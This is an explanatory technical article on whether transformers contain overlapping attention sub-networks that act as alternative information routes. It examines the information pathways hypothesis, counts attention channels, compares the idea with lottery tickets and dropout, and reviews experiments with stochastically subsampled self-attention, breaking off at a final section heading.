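# Overlapping Sub-networks as Alternative Information Routes in Transformers

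## What is a route for information in a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each item. It updates these vectors step by step, then uses them to make a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It is now the standard architecture for large language models, and researchers also apply it to images and molecules. Most of a transformer works on one item at a time. The exception is attention, a mechanism that updates the vector for one item with information from the vectors for others. A transformer applies attention repeatedly, so information can get from one place in the sequence to another by an enormous number of routes.

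How those routes are organized is an open question. They might form a single mechanism in which most parts depend on the rest, or many overlapping sub-networks that can each do the job alone. *The Information Pathways Hypothesis* (Hussain, Zaki and Subramanian, 2023) proposes roughly the second. To decide between them, we need a fairly exact idea of what a route is and how many there are.

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

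A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and each token in the input has a numbered position. The model first looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. It also needs information about word order, which the original transformer supplied by adding a second vector that depends on the position. Both vectors had 512 entries.

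The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same learned weights at every position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that attention is the only component that takes in the vectors of other tokens. Any route between two positions must therefore run through attention, so one can map the routes by looking at attention alone, although the feed-forward parts may change the information that travels along them.

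Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{attention}_i, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{feedforward}(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. A layer can thus use something that a much earlier layer wrote, and information can stay where it is through a layer whose attention does nothing with it. (This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector. Most current models apply it to the input of each part, so the sum itself stays intact. The original transformer applied it after each addition.) When the last layer has finished, the model converts the vector at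 the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

### How attention moves information

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for attention with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." If the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road instead of the chicken. To represent such a sentence properly, the model has to combine information from several positions.

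The unit that does this is an attention head. For each position it multiplies the vector there by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ is what the head compares against the keys of other positions, and the values are what it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all positions as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

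$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query, 64 in the original model. The product $QK^T$ holds a score for every pair of positions, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their total, so that every weight is positive and each row sums to one. If position $i$ has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, it reads from them with weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds up the three values in those proportions, and after one more learned matrix the result goes into the residual stream at position $i$.

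Each entry $A_{ij}$ of the attention matrix $A$ is the weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$. One such entry, in one head of one layer, is an attention connection. The model computes these attention weights afresh for every input, using learned weights (the matrices that produce queries, keys and values) that stay fixed after training. The same learned weights can therefore produce different attention matrices for the tired chicken and the wide road.

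Models that predict text from left to right also use a causal mask, which sets the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so no position receives information from later ones. In such a model, the rows of $A$ are identical for the two chicken sentences up to and including the word "too", and only the row for the last word can differ.

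Each layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original transformer, each with its own query, key and value matrices. For each input, a model therefore produces one attention matrix per head in every layer. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads of a layer as independent and additive, since each computes its output without the others and the layer sums the results. This independence holds only within a layer, because heads in later layers read a residual stream that all the heads in earlier layers have written to.

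### From connections to channels

Suppose the position of "it" reads from the position of "chicken" in the first layer, and the position of "tired" reads from the position of "it" in the second. Information about the chicken then reaches "tired" without a direct connection between the two. In general, position $k$ reads from $j$ in one layer, and $i$ reads from $k$ in the next. Such a chain of attention connections, one per layer, is a channel.

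Matrix multiplication keeps track of channels. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, average the heads in each layer and then multiply the attention matrices of successive layers. For two layers the entry of the product for positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(A^{(2)}A^{(1)})_{ij}=\sum_k A^{(2)}_{ik}A^{(1)}_{kj}$$

Each term in the sum is one channel, and its size is the product of the attention weights along it. The total measures how much position $i$ draws on $j$ through attention, but we can't tell from it which intermediate position the information passed through.

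With one head per layer, each channel from $j$ to $i$ over $l$ layers corresponds to one choice of where the information sits after each layer except the last. There are $N$ possible positions after each of these $l-1$ layers, so there are $N^{l-1}$ channels. With 4 positions and 3 layers, there are $4^2=16$ channels from the first position to the last.

A causal mask lowers the count, because each step must now go to the same position or a later one. Six of the sixteen drop out. The chain 1→3→2→4, for instance, would need position 2 to read from position 3. Ten remain:

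| Channel from position 1 to position 4 | Product of attention weights if every position reads evenly |
|---|---|
| 1→1→1→4 | 1/4 |
| 1→1→2→4 | 1/8 |
| 1→1→3→4 | 1/12 |
| 1→1→4→4 | 1/16 |
| 1→2→2→4 | 1/16 |
| 1→2→3→4 | 1/24 |
| 1→2→4→4 | 1/32 |
| 1→3→3→4 | 1/36 |
| 1→3→4→4 | 1/48 |
| 1→4→4→4 | 1/64 |

The general formula with a mask is $\binom{i-j+l-1}{l-1}$. Having $H$ heads per layer multiplies either count by $H^l$, since each of the $l$ steps can go through any head in its layer. Two heads per layer therefore turn the ten channels into eighty. The residual stream adds more routes if one counts them separately, because information can also stay at a position without passing through attention. Including routes that skip layers in this way raises the ten to 25. Hussain and colleagues give $N^{l-1}$ as the least number of ways two positions can communicate. That is right for attention without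 a mask, but the example shows that the number of channels is smaller with a causal mask and a single head.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) works out the full graph of operations behind one next-token prediction, for a 100-token input to a model of ordinary size, with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. The graph has 5,022,103 links, and all but about nine thousand of them are attention links. By the formula above, these links form roughly $10^{78}$ routes from the first position to the last. That is too many to list, but the strongest route is easy to find. *RIFT* (2026), a method for tracing which tokens influence an answer, finds it with a shortest-path search in which the number of steps per layer grows only with the square of the input length.

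### Why the count says less than it seems to

The channels reuse the same few connections, so a large number of channels does not guarantee many spare routes. In the small example, every channel leaves position 1 through one of four connections in the first layer, so at most four of the ten channels can have no connections in common. In the larger model, the last position has 32 heads and 100 positions to read from in the final layer, so every channel ends with one of 3,200 connections. At most 3,200 of the $10^{78}$ channels can therefore be wholly separate.

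The model also cannot strengthen or weaken one channel separately from the others. When position 4 reads from position 3 in the last layer of the example, position 3 holds a mixture of what arrived by 1→1→3, 1→2→3 and 1→3→3. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) makes the general point that a position sets the weight of its own direct read from a source but cannot isolate that source's contribution inside the vectors of the positions in between. An experimenter who cuts the connection from 3 to 4 cuts all three channels at once.

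Channels also exist whether or not the model has any use for them. The softmax never gives a permitted connection a weight of exactly zero, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, so all ten channels in the example carry something on every input. The number of channels from a position also affects how much influence it has. Position 1 has ten channels to position 4, while positions 2, 3 and 4 have six, three and one. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) analyses a network before any training, when each position reads about evenly from itself and everything before it, as in the right-hand column of the table. The ten products in that column add up to 0.72, so the last position draws 72% of its attention-borne information from the first position after three layers, against 25% after one. A fuller version of the analysis, which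 includes the residual connections, matched the measured influence of each position in an untrained 24-layer model with a rank correlation of 0.99. Since some routes can carry heavy traffic before the network has learned anything, heavy traffic alone doesn't show that a route serves a purpose.

### Taking parts away

Researchers find out which routes matter by removing some and seeing how the predictions change. Removing a component's contribution is called ablation. Researchers can replace the contribution with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and these three methods can give different results.

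A sub-model is the same transformer, with all its learned weights, run with only some of its attention connections. A connection can be dropped either after the softmax or before it. Kervadec and colleagues drop it after, so removing the third of the earlier weights (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) would leave 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to less than one. Hussain and colleagues leave out the unwanted positions before the softmax, so the remaining weights would grow to 0.73 and 0.27 and still sum to one. In the second method, the remaining connections therefore partly compensate for the missing one, even if the model has learned no redundancy.

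A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the links between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task. For example, researchers have described circuits for making a verb agree with its subject. An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined, usually by averaging. These models may be separately trained networks or sub-models of a single network.

The usual measure of a language model's predictions is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/20 has a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

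The literature uses "sub-network" for two different things. In research on pruning, it usually means a subset of the learned weights, which is the same for every input. The best-known claim about such subsets is Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, that a dense, randomly initialised network already contains a very sparse set of weights that can match the whole network when trained alone. A sub-network of attention connections instead keeps all the learned weights and restricts which positions attend to which, and the best choice of connections may change from one sentence to the next. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the input's length, while the number of learned weights is fixed. The two kinds of sub-network overlap in one case, since deleting an attention head's weights also removes all of its connections. Otherwise, evidence about one kind is weak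 evidence about the other, and a model that tolerates losing 90% of its attention connections might not tolerate losing 90% of its weights.

The alternative routes here are sets of connections. Hussain and colleagues ask whether all of the exponentially many ways for two positions to communicate contribute to a transformer's performance. If most do not, we would still need to find out whether the rest can replace one another or whether the model needs them all together.

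## What does the information pathways hypothesis claim?

Hussain and colleagues propose that most of the routes information can take through a transformer contribute nothing, and that the useful routes form groups, each of which can perform the model's task without the others. They call such a group an information pathway. On this view, a transformer is a kind of ensemble of its own sub-models.

The information pathways hypothesis is meant to explain why a transformer can train well even when each position attends to only a random subset of the others, redrawn at every step. This method is called stochastically subsampled self-attention (SSA).

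### The definitions

An information pathway is a set of channels that can together form "a proper representation" of one position. For the last word of the chicken sentence, one pathway might contain a direct channel from "chicken" and another from "it". A different pathway might get information about the chicken through "cross". Pathways may overlap, so both could use the same channel from "it". Hussain and colleagues define a sub-model as containing only some of the pathways. They call a pathway important if it improves predictions on new data. The rest are either redundant or make predictions worse by fitting chance patterns in the training data.

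The definition doesn't specify how good a representation must be to count as proper. The number of pathways is also unclear, since the paper mentions "many such pathways" in one place and "a small number" in another. The number alone means little, however. The small example with four positions and three layers has 30 attention connections. Suppose five of them suffice for some prediction and the other 25 do no harm. Then any set containing those five also suffices, and there are $2^{25}$ such sets, about 34 million. The claim is substantial only if it is about sets in which every connection is needed, or sets that share few connections with each other.

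### How attention merges pathways

If pathways can work alone, something has to combine them when they are all present. For Hussain and colleagues this is attention itself, and for a single head the mathematics bears them out. Split the positions that $i$ reads from into groups, and let $w_s$ be the total attention weight on group $s$. If the head could read only from that group, with the others left out before the softmax, its output would be

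$$o_s=\frac{1}{w_s}\sum_{j\in s}A_{ij}v_j \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_j A_{ij}v_j=\sum_s w_s\,o_s$$

The full output is therefore exactly a weighted average of the separate groups' outputs. For example, if three positions have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and we put the first in one group and the other two in another, the groups' outputs get weights of 0.67 and 0.33. This is why a model trained with SSA can go back to full attention without needing its outputs rescaled by hand.

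The equality doesn't hold for a whole transformer. Cutting connections in one layer changes the vectors the next layer receives, and that layer computes its attention weights from them. The average of the sub-models' predictions can therefore differ from the full model's prediction.

### Five claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

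| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A few attention connections suffice for any given input | Predictions get steadily worse as connections go, even with the best choice of which to keep |
| Many different sets suffice | With the connections of one sufficient set banned, a thorough search finds no other |
| Each set works without the others | Sets that do useful work in the full model fail when experimenters cut the rest |
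| Each set can learn without the others | A set that works after ordinary training learns much less when it is the only one present from the start |
| Which sets matter varies with the input, but follows a predictable distribution | One fixed set does equally well on all inputs, or past inputs give no help in guessing which connections matter on new ones |

There is good evidence that transformers can work with few of their attention connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes models of up to 7 billion parameters that, after some further training, kept their original loss with about 0.4% of these connections. The pathways hypothesis requires that some of the other 99.6% could do the same work as the connections that were kept. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that many attention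 patterns may be redundant noise. If so, the surplus connections are idle and need not include any alternative routes.

The predictable distribution that Hussain and colleagues have in mind is mainly based on distance. They expect useful connections to be mostly short in the early layers and longer in the later ones, so they sample nearby positions more often. This predicts which connections are useful for the average input. *Even Sparser Graph Transformers* (2024) tries to predict them for each particular input, using the attention scores of a small network to choose which connections to sample. Ram and colleagues (2025) provide some support for making the choice depend on the input in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*. They found that sparse attention learned faster and generalised better than standard attention when the pattern depended on the input, but had no such advantage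 when it did not. Those models had sparse attention built in, so the result is only indirect evidence about routes inside an ordinary transformer.

### What "independent" could mean

Hussain and colleagues write that pathways "can work independently" and can also learn independently. They further take independence to mean that the presence or absence of one pathway does not harm another. The comparison with an ensemble suggests yet another meaning, because averaging several models helps most when their errors are uncorrelated. So a pathway might be independent in that it

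- suffices alone,
- is unaffected by the removal of another,
- is trainable separately, or
- makes errors uncorrelated with those of other pathways.

A small example shows how these differ. Suppose a model has to name the animal in the chicken sentence. One head at the last position gives half its attention to "chicken" and half to "cross", which received the same information from "chicken" in an earlier layer. Both positions carry a signal of 1, so the head's output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The model answers correctly if this output is at least 0.8.

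If we cut the read from "cross" before the softmax, the weight on "chicken" rises from 0.5 to 1, the signal stays at 1, and the answer is still right. The same happens if we cut the other read instead. Either route suffices alone, but only because its contribution doubles when the other is cut before the softmax. If we cut one read after the softmax, the remaining signal is 0.5 and the model fails. Whether a route counts as sufficient can therefore depend on how the experimenter removes the others.

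The reverse is also possible. For example, the two reads could be in separate heads of the same layer, with one carrying the information that the animal is a bird and the other that it lives on a farm. Removing one head would not change the other's output, but neither output alone would be enough to identify a chicken.

Different routes can still make the same errors. In the original arrangement, both routes start from the word "chicken", so a misspelling there could mislead both. Suppose a model has three routes, each wrong on 10% of inputs, and goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the model is wrong on 2.8% of inputs. If all three routes fail on the same inputs, it is wrong on 10%, the same as with one route. Finding sub-models whose errors differ enough to help may take deliberate work. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) develops techniques for splitting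 large models, including vision transformers, into diverse sub-models, and *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2026) creates diverse ensemble members by pruning attention heads.

Training complicates this further because both reads in the example use the same query, key and value matrices. The head might learn to pass on the name of an animal through the direct read. After training, the route through "cross" would work alone, although it might never have developed without the direct read. Heads do affect each other's training in a similar way. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), small transformers had to learn several attention patterns for one task. All the heads first converged on the most important pattern and only later specialised in different ones, so what each head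 ended up doing depended on the others.

### Random connections instead of whole pathways

The main weakness of the hypothesis is that nobody has isolated a pathway. Hussain and colleagues define a sub-model as a collection of pathways, but in their experiments a sub-model is a random sample of connections. They infer the pathways from how well these samples perform. They argue that if pathways depended on one another, a random selection should do drastically worse than the full model, and it does not.

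Such samples probably contain few complete pathways. In the language experiments, a sample typically keeps a quarter of the connections. If each connection has an independent one-in-four chance of survival, a three-connection pathway survives in one sample out of 64, and a ten-connection pathway in about one in a million. The real odds are better, because SSA keeps or drops a position for many queries at once and favours nearby positions, but they still fall quickly as the pathway gets larger.

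Hussain and colleagues expect incomplete pathways to add some noise, which the network can ignore as long as the complete ones send a strong enough signal, much as an ensemble tolerates a few weak members. But by the arithmetic above, most pathways should be incomplete unless they are very small. For the samples to perform as well as they do, pathways would have to be tiny or extremely numerous, or fragments of pathways would have to be useful too. I find the last option the most natural, but it is awkward for the hypothesis, because if fragments are useful, it isn't clear why the complete pathway should be the unit of interest. The model might simply lose a little accuracy with each connection it loses.

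The argument about training has a similar gap. The validation loss of a model trained on a quarter of its connections stayed close to that of the dense model for most of the run, and Hussain and colleagues take this as verification that pathways can learn independently. But SSA draws a new sample at each step, so over the 64,000 steps of one language experiment, an average pair of positions would have been connected in about 16,000. No pathway trained without the others, and Hussain and colleagues point out that a pathway left out of one step still learns indirectly because it shares its weights with those in the sample. This helps SSA as a training method but makes it a poor test of separate learning. Such a test would require fixing a set of connections for each input and training on those alone.

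### Comparison with lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin ran this kind of test for weights. Under their lottery ticket hypothesis, restated in full in *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), a sparse set of weights (the winning ticket), trained from its original starting values, can match the whole network in no more training steps. To find one, they train the network, delete the smallest weights (typically 20% of those left), reset the rest to their starting values, and repeat. At 20% per round, about 21% of the weights remain after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. According to the Alignment Forum post *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, their small network for recognising handwritten digits did better than the full network with 21.1% of its weights and about as well with 3.6%.

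Hussain and colleagues present their hypothesis as a claim about attention similar to the lottery ticket hypothesis. But a pathway is harder to test than a ticket because it changes with the input, so there is no single mask to extract and retrain.

The lottery ticket idea has changed since 2018. In deeper networks, resetting the weights to their values from early in training gives more stable tickets than resetting them to their initial values, according to *One Loop, Two Gains*. Finding tickets is still slow. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that the standard method took 95 minutes on a small image classifier, while a new search took 8 minutes and found a more accurate ticket of the same size. In a related result, Wang et al. (2026) proved in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling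 Laws* that any ordinary network can be made much smaller without changing its learning dynamics.

Recent work makes it less clear that a lottery ticket is self-contained. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, found that sparse retraining often rebuilds the same feature in a different part of a toy network, so the particular weights matter less than the arrangement of features. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, go further and argue that treating subnetworks in isolation is misleading, partly because perturbing the rest of the network can make a winning ticket fail. Such a ticket can be trained separately but is still affected by the rest of the network, a distinction that also matters for pathways.

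The closest parallel to many alternative pathways comes from Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They used reinforcement learning to train pretrained language models on mathematics and on sorting names, updating only a random 1% of the weights. They tried 20 such subsets, which hardly overlapped, and nearly all did at least as well as updating every weight.

This doesn't mean that the models contained 20 separate mechanisms, because the other 99% of the weights stayed in use at their old values and no subset ever ran alone. Adewuyi and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require separate mechanisms. They argue that this kind of training changes a model's behaviour in only a few directions at each step (about 44, by their estimate, in a model with 490 million weights), and that almost any large enough random subset of weights can produce the same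 changes. Attention could work similarly. If a prediction needs only a little information from the context, many sets of connections may be able to supply it, whether or not the model has learned distinct routes.

### Comparison with dropout

Hussain and colleagues also draw on an older idea about dropout, a training method that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step. Many researchers think of each step as training a different, thinned-out network, with the full network approximating their average. Hussain and colleagues believe that dropout applied to attention weights trains an ensemble of pathways in the same way.

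In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) replaced the random zeroing in transformers with a fixed penalty added to the training loss. On image classification, audio classification and action detection, the penalty worked as well as ordinary dropout or better. A transformer can evidently get the benefits of dropout without sampling sub-networks. Better performance on new data with SSA is therefore only weak evidence, by itself, that the model is an ensemble.

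### Who has tested or used it

As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of the 2023 experiments or a direct test of the hypothesis.

The original researchers, Hussain, Zaki and Subramanian, reused a pattern from SSA in *Triplet Interaction Improves Graph Transformers* (2024). Their "source dropout", used in models that predict the properties of molecules, hides some atoms from all the others for one layer. In a 12-layer model, it slightly reduced the average error in predicting an energy gap, from 80.5 to 80.1 thousandths of an electronvolt. They present source dropout as a way to make the model robust and do not test for pathways. Hussain's doctoral dissertation, *Transformers for graph learning* (2025), restates the hypothesis in nearly the same words as the original paper.

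## Can a transformer be trained on randomly sampled attention connections?

It can, under two conditions. Hussain and colleagues trained a language model mostly on a quarter of its attention matrix, and it ended up slightly better than the same network trained on all of it. But the sampling had to favour nearby positions, and the last part of training used full attention. Both conditions affect what we can conclude about pathways from this result.

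### Earlier ways of dropping attention at random

Researchers first disabled parts of attention at random as regularisation, to stop a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. *DropAttention* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2019) deleted either single attention connections or whole columns of the attention matrix, which hides one position from all the others. Its best setting raised a translation model's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 27.3 to 28.3. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) switched off entire heads instead, most often at the start and end of training. This raised BLEU from 28.7 to 29.4 on a larger model, where ordinary dropout on the attention weights had no effect.

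Both methods compute everything first and then discard part of it, so they save no computation. BigBird, which Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces computation by giving each position only a mixture of nearby, random and global connections. Unlike SSA, it keeps the same pattern during and after training.

### How SSA chooses connections

In attention, each position is both a target, which reads, and a source, which other positions read from. SSA keeps every position as a target, but each target can read from only some of the sources.

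The simpler version, unbiased SSA, shuffles the list of source positions and keeps the first $k$. All $N$ targets attend to the same $k$ sources, so a head computes $Nk$ scores instead of $N^2$. With 3,072 tokens and $k=768$, it computes a quarter of the full attention matrix.

Locally biased SSA prefers sources near the target:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the index of every source position, and sort the positions by the result:

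$$\mathcal{P}=\text{argsort}(1+n_1,\;2+n_2,\;\dots,\;N+n_N),\qquad n_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

2. Cut the targets, in their original order, into $w$ equal windows. Do the same with the sources in their new order.
3. Let each target attend only to the source window with the same number as its own.

For example, with eight positions and two windows, the noise might be 0.3, 2.9, −0.4, 1.2, −1.6, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.2. The noisy indices are then 1.3, 4.9, 2.6, 5.2, 3.4, 6.1, 6.5 and 8.2, which puts the sources in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8. Targets 1 to 4 read from positions 1, 2, 3 and 5, and targets 5 to 8 read from 4, 6, 7 and 8. The noise means that distant positions can become connected after a few layers, whereas without it no information could cross between the two halves.

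Each target now has $N/w$ sources, so there are $N^2/w$ scores in total. The preference for nearby positions weakens as $\sigma$ grows. In the main language experiment, $\sigma$ rose from 20% of the input length in the first layer to 35% in the last, or from about 614 to 1,075 tokens. The windows were 768 tokens long, so the preference was fairly weak.

All heads in a layer use the same random sample of sources, as do all the texts in a batch on the same machine. The sampled sources therefore form a shorter list that ordinary dense matrix multiplication can process without special software. But if two heads in a layer read the same source, SSA removes it for both or for neither, so the results can't show whether one head could stand in for the other.

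For text generation, Hussain and colleagues sample sources separately for each window, from the positions up to that window's end. The causal mask still hides any source that comes after the target. With four windows, the first has 768 positions to draw from and uses all of them, so the sampling removes connections only for later positions.

Training can end with a phase of full attention that lasts up to a tenth of the model's passes through the data. Hussain and colleagues consider this phase unnecessary if the model has been computing at least half of the attention matrix.

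### Why losing most sources need not ruin the output

SSA removes sources before the softmax, which then divides the full weight among those that remain. Suppose a head gives four sources weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and their values are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The output is 0.8. If only the first and third sources remain, the softmax rescales their weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is still 0.8. If only the last two remain, the output is 0.

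The earlier formula for splitting a head's output into groups of sources also gives the size of the error. If $o_{\text{kept}}$ and $o_{\text{dropped}}$ are the outputs of the two groups, and the dropped sources had a total weight of $\delta$, then

$$o_{\text{full}}-o_{\text{kept}}=\delta\,(o_{\text{dropped}}-o_{\text{kept}})$$

The error is large only if the dropped sources had a lot of weight and carried different information from the rest. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which covers a different method with the same initials, proves a bound that also shrinks in proportion to $\delta$. The bound can far overestimate the error when sources carry the same information. In the example, dropping the second and fourth sources removes half the weight but causes no error.

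*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) suggests another way to see why sampling can work. It treats the attention weights as probabilities and the output as the expected value, which a sample of sources can estimate, much as a poll estimates an average. But SSA chooses sources regardless of their weights, and its estimates do not average to the correct output, even in the version called unbiased. Of the six possible pairs of sources in the example, one gives 1, four give 0.8 and one gives 0, so the mean is 0.7.

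Ordinary dropout would double the two surviving weights instead of making them sum to one. Its mean is exactly 0.8, but single samples range from 0 to 1.6. Renormalising introduces a small systematic error but reduces noise. When Lin and colleagues dropped whole columns, renormalising gave higher accuracy than dropout's usual rescaling on all six text-classification datasets, including 82.75% against 78.25% on customer reviews. A model can also learn which connections to sample. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* samples each one with a probability computed from its query and key.

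Renormalisation can't help when the sample leaves out the only source of the information. At a sampling rate of 25%, any given layer omits that source three times out of four. If draws were independent, the source would be missing from all 16 layers only about 1% of the time. Training with SSA should therefore favour making the same read in several layers, which may create alternative routes that ordinary training would not.

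### What the experiments found

Hussain and colleagues compared sampled and dense training on five datasets. For WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, they trained a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters on inputs of 3,072 tokens. A similar model predicted raw Wikipedia text byte by byte (Enwik8), and another generated small images one colour value at a time (CIFAR-10). For classifying photographs (ImageNet), they used the Swin Transformer, which attends within small square windows of an image. The fifth dataset contained 3.8 million molecules, and the task was to predict an energy gap for each one.

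| Task and measure | Sampling | Dense | Sampled | Sampled, then full attention | Total compute relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, test perplexity | 25%, all layers | 17.98 | 18.13 | 17.60 | 78% |
| Enwik8, test bits per byte | 25%, all layers | 1.028 | 1.058 | 1.029 | 73% |
| Enwik8, test bits per byte | 25%, last 12 of 16 layers | 1.028 | 1.024 | 1.024 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | 25%, all layers | 2.789 | 2.796 | 2.774 | 77% |
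| ImageNet, accuracy | 25%, 10 of 12 layers | 81.89% | 80.56% | 81.15% | 91% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 25%, 6 of 12 layers | 81.89% | 81.23% | 81.60% | 97% |
| Molecules, mean error | 80% of atoms, all layers | 0.0905 | 0.0895 | 0.0876 | 94% |

Lower is better except for accuracy, and the compute figures include the final phase with full attention.

The WikiText-103 result is good evidence that sampled training can match dense training, but weaker evidence that it is better. The dense baseline of 17.98 came from a shortened training run. A published dense model of nearly the same design had already reached 17.68, and sampled training improves on that by only 0.08. Hussain and colleagues also report a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. For a similar 16-layer model on the same data, *Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) reports a standard deviation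 of 0.24 on the validation set.

On Enwik8, sampling connections in every layer hurt performance somewhat, but keeping the first four layers dense prevented this. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the important connections in shallow layers are harder to predict for characters than for words. A plausible reason is that spelling depends heavily on the previous character, which other characters can't easily replace.

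The ImageNet experiment includes something close to a control with fixed local attention. A Swin model with ordinary 7×7 windows reached 81.19% accuracy using 90% of the compute of the dense 14×14 model. A model with 14×14 windows and sampling in ten layers reached 81.15% using 91%. At about the same compute, random access to a wider area gave no better accuracy than full access to a small one. Sampling in only six layers did beat the 7×7 windows, but used only 3% less compute than the dense model.

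Molecules have no simple ordering, so Hussain and colleagues used unbiased sampling, which means a preference for nearby positions can't explain the molecule results. Hiding 20% or 30% of the atoms gave the lowest error after the final phase, 0.0876. Hiding half gave 0.0908, slightly worse than dense training.

### How much it saves

Hussain and colleagues claim a four- to eightfold saving, a figure Hussain repeats in the dissertation, but it covers only attention. In the WikiText-103 run with 25% sampling, total compute fell by 22% and memory by 35%, and training ran 1.27 times as fast.

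The gap arises because the rest of the network needs as much compute as before. Before the final phase, compute fell to 83%, 75%, 72% and 71% of the dense level with two, four, six and eight windows. These figures are consistent with the sampled part of attention making up about a third of the dense total, so even removing that part entirely would save only about a third.

Random attention can give a larger speedup on longer inputs. *Stochastic Attention* (Jin and Sui, 2026) timed a related method in which each position attends within a window of 256 randomly chosen neighbours. An attention layer using this method ran 1.5 times as fast as full attention on 2,048 tokens and 28 times as fast on 32,768.

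### Nearby positions do much of the work

The most revealing comparison in the SSA paper is between its two kinds of sampling. These are the test perplexities on WikiText-103, where dense training gives 17.98:

| Share of attention sampled | Locally biased | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.84 | 18.18 |
| 50%, then full attention | 17.68 | 17.69 |
| 25% | 18.13 | 20.15 |
| 25%, then full attention | 17.60 | 18.69 |

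At 50%, the choice of sampling method makes almost no difference after the final phase. At 25%, unbiased sampling is clearly worse, even after the final phase of full attention. The gap is wider on Enwik8, where unbiased sampling at 25% gives 1.287 bits per byte against 1.058.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that unbiased sampling includes the important pathways too rarely. They may be right, but that would limit the claim that there are many alternative routes. If many sufficient routes were spread widely across the text, a uniformly random quarter of the connections should usually include some of them. Either the routes are concentrated in nearby text, or each one needs too many connections for a random sample to include them all.

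Jin and Sui separated the effects of nearby and random connections more cleanly. They trained models with about 360 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity on WikiText was 51.34 with full attention, 57.05 with a fixed window of the 256 most recent positions, 75.83 with random neighbours, and 51.98 with the window and random neighbours combined. Nearby text thus provides most of the benefit of full attention, and random long-range connections can provide most of the rest.

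The comparison is not quite even. The causal mask handicaps the purely random model by removing about half of the random neighbours, while the combined model has twice the attention budget and some extra parameters. Testing a local window of 512 would have shown how much of the improvement came from the bigger budget.

The order reversed when Jin and Sui imposed the same patterns on Qwen3-8B, a model already trained with full attention. With windows of 128 for processing the prompt, random neighbours gave an average accuracy of 70.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 71.5% for full attention and 62.2% for the local window. Shen and colleagues mention that trained models often put a lot of weight on the first few tokens, which may explain the difference. A local window always cuts those tokens off from later positions, whereas a random one sometimes keeps them. So the benefit of local sampling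 in training doesn't show that a trained model depends only on nearby text.

### Separate pathways or ordinary regularisation?

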